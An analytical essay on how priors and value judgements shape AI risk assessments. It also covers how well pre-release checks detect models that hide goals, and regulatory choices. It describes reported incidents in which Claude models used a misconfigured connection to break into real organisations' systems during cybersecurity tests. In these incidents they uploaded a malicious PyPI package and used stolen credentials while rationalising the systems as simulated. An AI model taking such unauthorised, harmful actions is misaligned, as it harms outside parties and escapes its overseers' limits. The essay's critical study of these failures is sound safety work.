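| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals | Chance of a clean result from a dangerous model | Tests of its ability to deceive and sabotage, limits on its reliability |

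Anthropic labels the first claim "prior expectations" and says that none of the three is enough alone. This unusual openness lets readers see how much each claim has to contribute.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in the third claim, that the model could not hide its goals, so that one dangerous model in ten could get through the whole assessment. Even a flawless result cuts the odds of danger by at most a factor of ten, so a 5% prior probability falls only to about 0.5%. To reach 1 in 10,000, the assessor would need either a prior of about 1 in 1,000 or, with the 5% prior, 99.8% confidence in the claim. Anthropic gives no such numbers, so readers cannot tell whether it relies more on a low prior or on high confidence in the claim.

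The first claim relies heavily on the record of earlier models. Anthropic reasons that people had used Opus 4.5 and its predecessors widely enough for coherent misaligned goals to have produced warning signs, and that Opus 4.6 is similar in its training and abilities. Using a predecessor's record can make even a conservative-looking prior optimistic, as the theorem about replacement systems showed. Anthropic accepts that the argument does not extend to all future models. It also considers a model that hides for months because it must avoid being caught, but thinks such a model would be very unlikely to appear unless intermediate failures came first.

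Anthropic also argues that its training tasks are too narrow to reward the pursuit of power. It had no precise definition of "narrow", so it gave Opus 4.5 the training code and asked it to score each environment out of 100, where 100 meant a serious concern. None of the environments that Opus 4.5 scored got more than 18. This is some evidence for the claim, but Opus 4.5 was the immediate predecessor of the model being assessed, and the report doesn't show how often a dangerous environment would also score this low.

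Anthropic is more cautious in the report about misbehaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. It says its evidence against such misbehaviour is weaker and depends more on which scenarios it tested, and it assumes that some rare forms may remain undiscovered. A business simulation not meant to test alignment had already revealed mildly concerning behaviour that the main assessment had not predicted.

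Other assessments also rely on conclusions about earlier models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, reached a similar verdict on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the pilot report also applied that verdict to future models within a stated scope. Because those models did not yet exist, the verdict on them could be based only on background belief. In July 2026, Anthropic relied partly on its earlier "very low" rating for Claude Fable 5 when it assessed Claude Opus 5. If each assessment relies on the previous one, an early mistake can carry over to assessments of later models.

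### What the outside reviewers accepted

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two parts of the February report. It agreed with both verdicts but not with all the reasons for them.

On sabotage, METR (2026) judged several of the supporting claims to be weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

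The second review covered the risk that a model could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had cited a survey of its own staff's use of the model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because it had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had only had the original report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

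METR reached the same verdict as Anthropic but by a partly different route, so it did not confirm Anthropic's argument. The difference adds some independent support for the conclusion, but it also shows that the published evidence was not enough on its own to support it.

Both reviews also treat the absence of reported incidents as evidence of safety. This is legitimate, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely people were to notice and report an incident. Suppose a dangerous model has a 50% chance of causing a serious incident within some period and a safe one has a 5% chance. If every incident would be reported, a period with no reports lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from a prior of 5% to 2.7%. If only one in four would be reported, the probability falls only to 4.5%.

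### The 2026 incidents

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of Claude Mythos 5 as "very low". On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during testing.

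In September Anthropic published a much fuller analysis and added a fourth incident. All four happened in exercises that required a model to break into a target machine and find secret text. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

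Anthropic's checks before release had not shown a risk of anything this severe. The company had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

These events are strong evidence that some models will take reckless actions to finish a task. They are only weak evidence of secret long-term goals, because the models kept working on the assigned task and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal what they did. They are also evidence about how well the pre-release checks work, which changes how much weight any clean result from those checks should get.

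Suppose an assessor initially thought the checks were equally likely to catch 90% or 50% of dangerous models. A miss is five times as probable if the true figure is 50%, so after one miss, the expected share of dangerous models that pass the checks rises from 30% to 43%. (The four incidents count as one miss here because they all came from one partner's exercises and had similar causes.) With a 5% prior probability of danger and a 95% pass rate for safe models, a clean result now lowers the probability of danger to 2.3%, rather than 1.6%. If the incidents also lead the assessor to raise the prior for the next model to 10%, the probability of danger after a clean result is 4.8%, about three times the original 1.6%.

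Estimating how often such behaviour happens is harder. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The three incidents it found involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic then recreated the conditions in a simulated exercise and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person. The rate was 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

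The rates of 1 in 23,500 and 82% come from very different reference classes. The first covers several models and many runs in which the temptation probably never arose, while the second comes from a setup in which an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic does not know how often the same conditions arise in ordinary use, so neither figure is an estimate of the risk there.

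In every harmful run, the model had expressed the belief that something about the situation was fake, and in the simulation it was right. A model that is more reckless when it thinks nothing is real may, unexpectedly, look worse in tests than in use. But this is limited comfort, because in the original incidents Mythos 5 said the same thing while it was attacking real systems.

### How Anthropic changed its mind

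Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents was too charitable. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because the models regularly referred to the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. Researchers later restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and gave it clearer signs that the systems were real. Its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the reasoning was biased towards finishing the task, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

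A model may write "this is a simulation" either because it believes so or because it is rationalising. If the statement is about equally likely in both cases, it should leave the prior almost unchanged. Much of what the July account reported as a finding was therefore a favourable assumption. The restarted runs were better evidence because the two explanations predicted different behaviour in them.

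A decision during the training of Mythos 5 shows the same problem with weak tests. Anthropic trained one version with extra tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not properly finish a job, and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic had seen between runs. Employees found this version more usable, so Anthropic released it. In later experiments, a version with a broader set of such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now calls removing those tasks a mistake. The original tests were too noisy to show whether the difference was harmful, so the choice depended on what people already believed about the extra training.

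The fourth incident also affects an earlier judgement by METR, which had drawn reassurance from weeks of public use without major incidents. The incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, before the February report, but Anthropic did not find it until August. It happened in a private test, so it does not contradict METR's statement, but it shows that a record can look clean for months because nobody has found the problem. Before Anthropic disclosed it, a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress had complained that the company had not fully answered whether the first three incidents were the only ones. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts has since found no others as serious, which is much better evidence than the earlier lack of reported incidents.

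Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk in its risk report of 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic later described the new level as "low rather than very low" and attributed the change to increased uncertainty after the incidents. In a passage of the August report quoted by thezvi, Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating.

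Anthropic revised its trust in the argument more than the argument's conclusion. Ord and colleagues recommended this correction for very low estimates, and it was a move in the right direction. Nobody outside the company can check whether it was large enough, because they don't know what probability "low" means. thezvi, who would lean towards "medium", also complains that the labels are unclear, and adds that the August arguments were weaker than expected, so reading them made the risk seem slightly higher.

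### Putting numbers on a safety case

Some researchers have tried to state the missing probabilities. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, in which evidence supports small claims, which support a larger one. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) asked how confident anyone could be in the main conclusion of one such case, that a model lacks the ability to cause harm through cyber misuse.

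They found it hard to express that confidence as a number, but found that trying can improve the safety case. To estimate confidence in the smallest claims, they adapted the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates and revises them over several rounds. Language models fill every role in their version, which makes the process easier to repeat and inspect. They also propose a way to decide which possible objections to investigate first.

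Repeatable estimates can still be inaccurate. If the panel's members are copies of one model, or were trained on much the same text, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to ten independent ones. The method makes the prior visible, but someone still has to compare it with outcomes.

As in the multi-step models of catastrophe, the combined probability also depends on how the claims are related. If the main conclusion needs five smaller claims and the panel is 95% sure of each, the conclusion's probability could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. It is 77% if the claims are independent. Most readers shown five claims at 95% would probably guess a figure nearer the top of that range.

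### A guarantee that depends on the prior

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues ask how to bound the harm from an AI agent when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They want a system that estimates the probability of harm before the agent acts and stays cautious while several theories still fit the data.

The proof starts from a fact about Bayesian updating. Bad luck in the data can make the true theory look less probable, but it is unlikely to do so by a large factor. If P is the prior probability of the true theory and d is a small number such as 0.05, then with probability at least 1 − d the posterior of the true theory never falls below

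d × P

however much data arrives. A cautious system can therefore keep every theory whose posterior is above some cutoff lower than d × P, and assume the worst harm probability that any of them gives. With probability at least 1 − d, the true theory is on the list, so the real probability of harm is no higher than the system's figure.

The guarantee thus depends on P, which nobody knows because nobody knows which theory is true. If d is 0.05, the cutoff has to be below 1 in 2,000 when P is 1 in 100, and below 1 in 20 million when P is 1 in a million. A designer who assumes P is 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in a million may set the cutoff too high, drop the true theory, and lose the guarantee without any warning. If the prior leaves out the true theory, P is zero and no cutoff works.

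A lower cutoff is safer but keeps more far-fetched theories on the list, and one of them may predict disaster from almost any action, which would leave the agent able to do very little. Bengio and colleagues still need a prior, but they replace a vague worry about it with the definite question of how small a probability the designer might have given to the true theory.

### The case for qualitative verdicts

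Developers have reasons for using words instead of numbers. In the August report, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic says that the probabilities of harm from automated research are "difficult to assess" and that its staff have no consensus on a specific likelihood. A single number would hide that disagreement, and readers might mistake it for a measurement. A written argument also lets reviewers challenge particular claims, as METR did. Barrett and colleagues' finding that quantification is hard also supports the developers' choice.

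These are good objections to publishing one precise figure, but they do not apply to a range. If its staff disagree, Anthropic could publish the lowest and highest probabilities they find reasonable. Verbal ratings also give less information than numbers when risks change gradually. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and a reader cannot tell whether the risk had risen by 10% or tenfold.

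The April report includes a section on observations that could change its assessment. A developer could build on this by stating, before release, how likely it thinks a dangerous model would be to pass each main test and what kind of incident would raise the risk rating by one level. It would not need to give an overall probability.

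## Whether caution belongs in the prior or in the decision

An official deciding whether to allow a system based on a safety assessment will want to be cautious if a mistake could be catastrophic. The assessor could build in that caution by starting from a prior that overstates the danger. The standard Bayesian advice is to keep the probability as accurate as possible and put the caution into the losses, meaning the weight the official gives to the harm.

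### The break-even probability

Suppose that releasing an AI model brings a benefit of 1 unit if all goes well, that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and that withholding the model brings nothing. If p is the probability that release ends in catastrophe, the expected gain from release is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,000

This is positive only if p is below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. The official should therefore refuse a model that is 99.8% likely to be harmless, and can reach that answer without exaggerating the danger.

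The same arithmetic can also favour boldness. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) applies it to Socrates' advice to seek knowledge even if we might never find it. With the values Jeffrey gives to knowledge and wasted effort, the search is worthwhile even if the chance of success is only 1 in 1,000.

### Caution counted twice

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of catastrophe of 1 in 5,000. Release then has an expected gain of about 0.8 units, so the official should allow it. But the assessor, to be cautious, reports 1 in 500. The official applies the same losses to that figure, finds an expected loss of about one unit, and refuses. Overstating the probability has the same effect as raising the loss from a catastrophe to 10,000 units, a value the official never chose.

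In a single decision, multiplying the odds of catastrophe by ten has the same effect as multiplying the harm assigned to it by ten, so caution can go in either place, provided that people count it only once. The placement matters when they use the same estimate for several decisions, because raising the estimate can make some of those decisions worse. Suppose a plant's old shutdown system fails once in 1,000 uses, and the best estimate for its replacement is once in 2,000. An assessor who cautiously raises that estimate fivefold, to 1 in 400, persuades the plant to keep the old system, which doubles the expected number of failures compared with replacing it.

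Hidden caution also compounds. If a test engineer, a modeller and a reviewer each double the risk estimate, the official receives one that is eight times too high. The pessimistic estimates for Apollo's subsystems compounded in much the same way. A prior that looks pessimistic before testing can also still give an optimistic estimate after tests find no failures.

### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

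The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot leave judgements about harm to someone else. He reasoned that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, which evidence never completely proves, so they must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Carl Hempel later called the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

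Jeffrey replied that scientists should do neither. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey, but not for a doctor to inoculate a child. The vet and the doctor then need different verdicts on the vaccine, but they can use the same probability because each can combine it with the losses in their own case.

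A developer who rates a risk as "very low" does not follow this advice, because someone had to decide which probabilities count as "very low". Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that science advisers have to make value judgements for pragmatic reasons.

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so has still judged the evidence strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he conceded that his proposal assumed a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and that the difficulties with it "may be fatal".

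MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, defends Jeffrey. An assessor who is unsure of a probability can average over its possible values to get a single figure, and can also tell the official how much new data might change that figure. This defence is good if the assessor has grounds for the weights. But the weights are a prior, and a record without failures may do little to correct them. Jeffrey's division of labour between assessor and official therefore works least well for rare failures.

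### Value judgements inside the assessment

*Acceptance, values, and probability* (2015) applies Rudner's argument directly to priors. As Parker and Winsberg explain it in *Values and evidence* (2017), when the evidence does not settle which probability curve should represent an assessor's beliefs, the assessor may legitimately choose partly by how bad the different errors would be.

Philosophers had already found similar choices in the data. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) examined research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of cancer in rats. Pathologists re-examined the same liver slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and each examination gave different results. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review disagreed on some slides, so they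 decided by majority vote. Their findings led Maine to relax its dioxin rules.

Dioxin will tend to look too safe if a pathologist calls every borderline growth harmless, and too dangerous if the pathologist calls them all cancerous. Douglas argues that pathologists who can foresee these consequences have to weigh them.

Another dispute was whether dioxin has a safe dose. At the lowest dose, the rats had no significant excess of cancer. But there were only 50 female rats at each dose, and if the dose caused cancer in an extra 1% of rats, a group that size would have a 60% chance of showing no extra cases. The result was compatible both with a safe dose and with a small risk at any dose, so scientists' background assumptions largely determined how they interpreted it. Countries that assumed a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than those that did not, such as the United States.

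In Douglas's account, values affect which errors scientists should take more care to avoid, but they are never evidence for a claim, so scientists should not believe a claim because they want it to be true.

A Bayesian could handle much of the dioxin case without choosing between the errors. Pathologists could record borderline growths as borderline, and analysts could calculate the risk under each reading of the slides. MacGillivray recommends this kind of approach, using several models, sensitivity analysis and a formal decision analysis with explicit values. It is better than a hidden choice because the regulator can see how much the disagreement matters. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) reply in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that no formal method can resolve every trade-off. They are right at least that somebody has to decide which models to include.

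Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, doubts that people can separate their beliefs from their values well enough to pass either one on to someone else. Suppose you ask a friend whether you can cross the road before a truck arrives. The answer depends on both when the friend expects the truck and how bad it would be if it hit you, and the friend may not know how much each contributed. This is a strong objection to relying on verdicts, but it is weaker against estimates, because the friend could say that the truck is probably six seconds away and let you decide whether to cross.

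Even a flat prior may involve a judgement about errors. Babic shows in *A Theory of Epistemic Risk* that starting at 50% minimises the risk of inaccuracy only for someone who thinks errors in either direction are equally bad. In one of his examples, a person who weighs them differently starts at 42%. But these errors are inaccurate beliefs, not deaths or financial losses, so the argument doesn't justify raising the probability of a catastrophe just because it would be terrible.

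Suppose the evidence allows any probability from 0.01% to 1%, a range that includes the break-even figure of 0.1%. An official who chooses 1% because a catastrophe would be so harmful has counted the harm twice, since the 1,000 units already include it. Another official might choose 1% because the evidence cannot rule it out. This is also a value judgement, but it is about how to act on weak evidence, and better evidence could change the decision.

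### Who should choose the prior

If choosing a prior can involve values, it matters whose values they are. MacGillivray describes the objection that scientists have no special authority to decide which social consequences are acceptable. The objection is stronger against a developer who profits from approval. Suppose the developer receives the whole benefit of 1 unit, but bankruptcy limits its loss to 50. Its break-even probability is then about 2%, roughly 20 times the public's. Choosing the most favourable prior it could defend might be enough to get approval, without falsifying any data. Its staff could do this in good faith, since people who have spent years on a product tend to believe in it.

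The developer usually knows the system best, so it should supply the evidence and may propose a prior. But somebody without a stake in approval should choose the final prior. MacGillivray thinks institutions are better placed than individual analysts to set default rules, because they have more time, expertise and authority. He also warns of problems when institutions do not state the assumptions behind those rules.

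Regulators could drift towards priors that are too pessimistic, because the public is likely to blame them for a disaster they allowed but may never hear about a useful system they blocked. They too should have to give evidence for their choice of prior.

### A sceptical prior set by the regulator

A regulator could require every developer to start from the same sceptical prior, such as a 5% chance that a model would cause a catastrophe if released. To bring this estimate below the break-even probability, the developer would need test results at least 53 times as probable from a safe model as from a dangerous one. A developer allowed to start from 0.5% would need a ratio of only about 5. A common prior stops developers from lowering this requirement by choosing their own starting point, but they can still meet it with good evidence.

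The downside depends on how many models are actually dangerous. Suppose developers submit 2,000 models, and the best available test passes every safe model and one in ten dangerous ones. A pass lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from the prior's 5% to about 0.5%, which is still too high for the regulator, so it refuses all of them.

| Truly dangerous models | Benefit lost by refusing all 2,000 | Expected harm avoided, beyond what the test prevents |
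|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 1,999 units | 100 units |
| 1 in 20 | 1,900 units | 10,000 units |

In the first row, a regulator using the sceptical prior withholds 1,999 safe and useful models, which does far more harm than good. In the second, refusing every model is clearly right. The regulator does not know which row is closer to the truth, so it needs evidence from outside the tests, such as the record of similar models, to justify a sceptical prior.

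### An explicit margin

Another approach is to leave the estimate alone and require it to be well below the permitted limit. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel recommended this in its 2014 report, calling for a "healthy margin" between the maximum acceptable risk and the calculated risk of a new rocket and crew capsule. Benjamin and colleagues point out that engineers on such projects routinely have to keep reserves for cost, schedule and mass, but not for calculated safety. They argue that omitting a safety margin amounts to assuming that unknown and underestimated risks are small.

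They suggest different margins for different kinds of project, based mainly on how far the early risks of the shuttle and other rockets exceeded the known ones. The table applies some of their suggestions to a limit of 0.1%.

| Type of system | Allowance for missing risks, as a multiple of the calculated risk | Highest calculated risk allowed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses, with the risk now level | 0 | 0.1% |
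| New, but with familiar technology and little time pressure | About 1 | 0.05% |
| New technology, significant time pressure, safety no higher a priority than cost or schedule | About 4 | 0.02% |
| Technology well beyond past experience, extreme time pressure, safety a much lower priority | Up to 9 | 0.01% |

An AI model that companies were racing to release might belong in one of the last two rows. But the figures do not come from the field of AI, and Benjamin and colleagues intend them only for systems that have already had a full risk assessment.

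A margin of this kind allows for risks missing from the calculation, while the losses measure how bad an accident would be, so using both does not count caution twice. Adding the margin would count caution twice if the assessor had already raised the estimate to cover the same missing risks. Stating the margin openly makes that mistake easier to spot, and the regulator can reduce the margin as experience accumulates.

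The main weakness of a margin is that it only multiplies the estimate. Multiplying NASA management's estimate of the failure risk for the shuttle's boosters by five would have raised it from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000, which was still far too low. A margin can also block good systems. If a model's calculated risk is 0.05% and the calculation leaves nothing out, a limit of 0.02% blocks the model and loses an expected gain of half a unit.

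### A burden of proof on the developer

A regulator could also refuse to approve any system unless its developer shows that the risk is below the limit. The developer, which has the best access to the system and the most to gain from approval, would then have to gather the evidence. If the evidence were inconclusive, the regulator would refuse the system without having to pretend that it is probably dangerous.

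The regulator still has to decide what counts as proof. To show with 95% classical confidence that the risk is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 independent releases without a catastrophe. Nobody can run that test before the first release, so a strict burden of proof could amount to a ban. Such a standard would keep out safe models along with dangerous ones, and could favour large companies that can afford years of testing.

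The regulator can reduce this loss by requiring less evidence when less is at stake. Suppose a trial with a small group of users would bring 0.2 units of benefit and could do at most 50 units of harm. The break-even probability is then about 0.4%, four times as high as for full release. Rudner's point about drugs and belt buckles also applies to two uses of the same system.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust forecasts of AI extinction, instead put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI. That protects developers' freedom, but it also lets companies release systems when the evidence is inconclusive, and people outside the company may bear most of the harm.

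Regulators can combine these arrangements, but they need to check for overlap. If a regulator's prior makes the estimated risk ten times too high, and a margin requires that estimate to be five times below the limit, the system has to be about 50 times safer than the break-even probability requires. The developer may also have to meet a demanding standard of proof.

### Acting when nobody knows

Critics of cautious rules sometimes object that "we do not know, so assume it is dangerous" is no better supported than "we do not know, so assume it is safe". Both are unsupported as claims about probability.

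Jeffrey made a similar point about choosing the option with the least bad worst case. The statistician Abraham Wald had shown that, under weak conditions, this rule gives the same answer as Bayesian reasoning from the least favourable prior. Jeffrey objected that the rule assumes nature cares what people want and arranges for what they fear most, just as considering only the best case assumes nature wants to please them. He still thought maximum caution was sometimes wise, but said nobody had explained when.

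Part of the answer is that an official can often wait and learn more, while nobody can undo a catastrophe. Suppose a further test would cost 0.1 units, including the delay. It would pass every safe model and catch nine out of ten that would cause a catastrophe. With the same benefit and losses as before, the best choice depends on the probability of catastrophe before the test:

| Probability of catastrophe | Best choice |
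|---|---|
| Below 1 in 9,000 | Release now |
| Between 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 112 | Test first, and release the model if it passes |
| Above 1 in 112 | Withhold |

An official who can say only that the probability is somewhere in the middle range does not need to assume the model is safe or dangerous, because testing first is the best choice throughout that range. But this depends on how good the test is. If it caught only one dangerous model in ten, testing first would not be the best choice at any probability.
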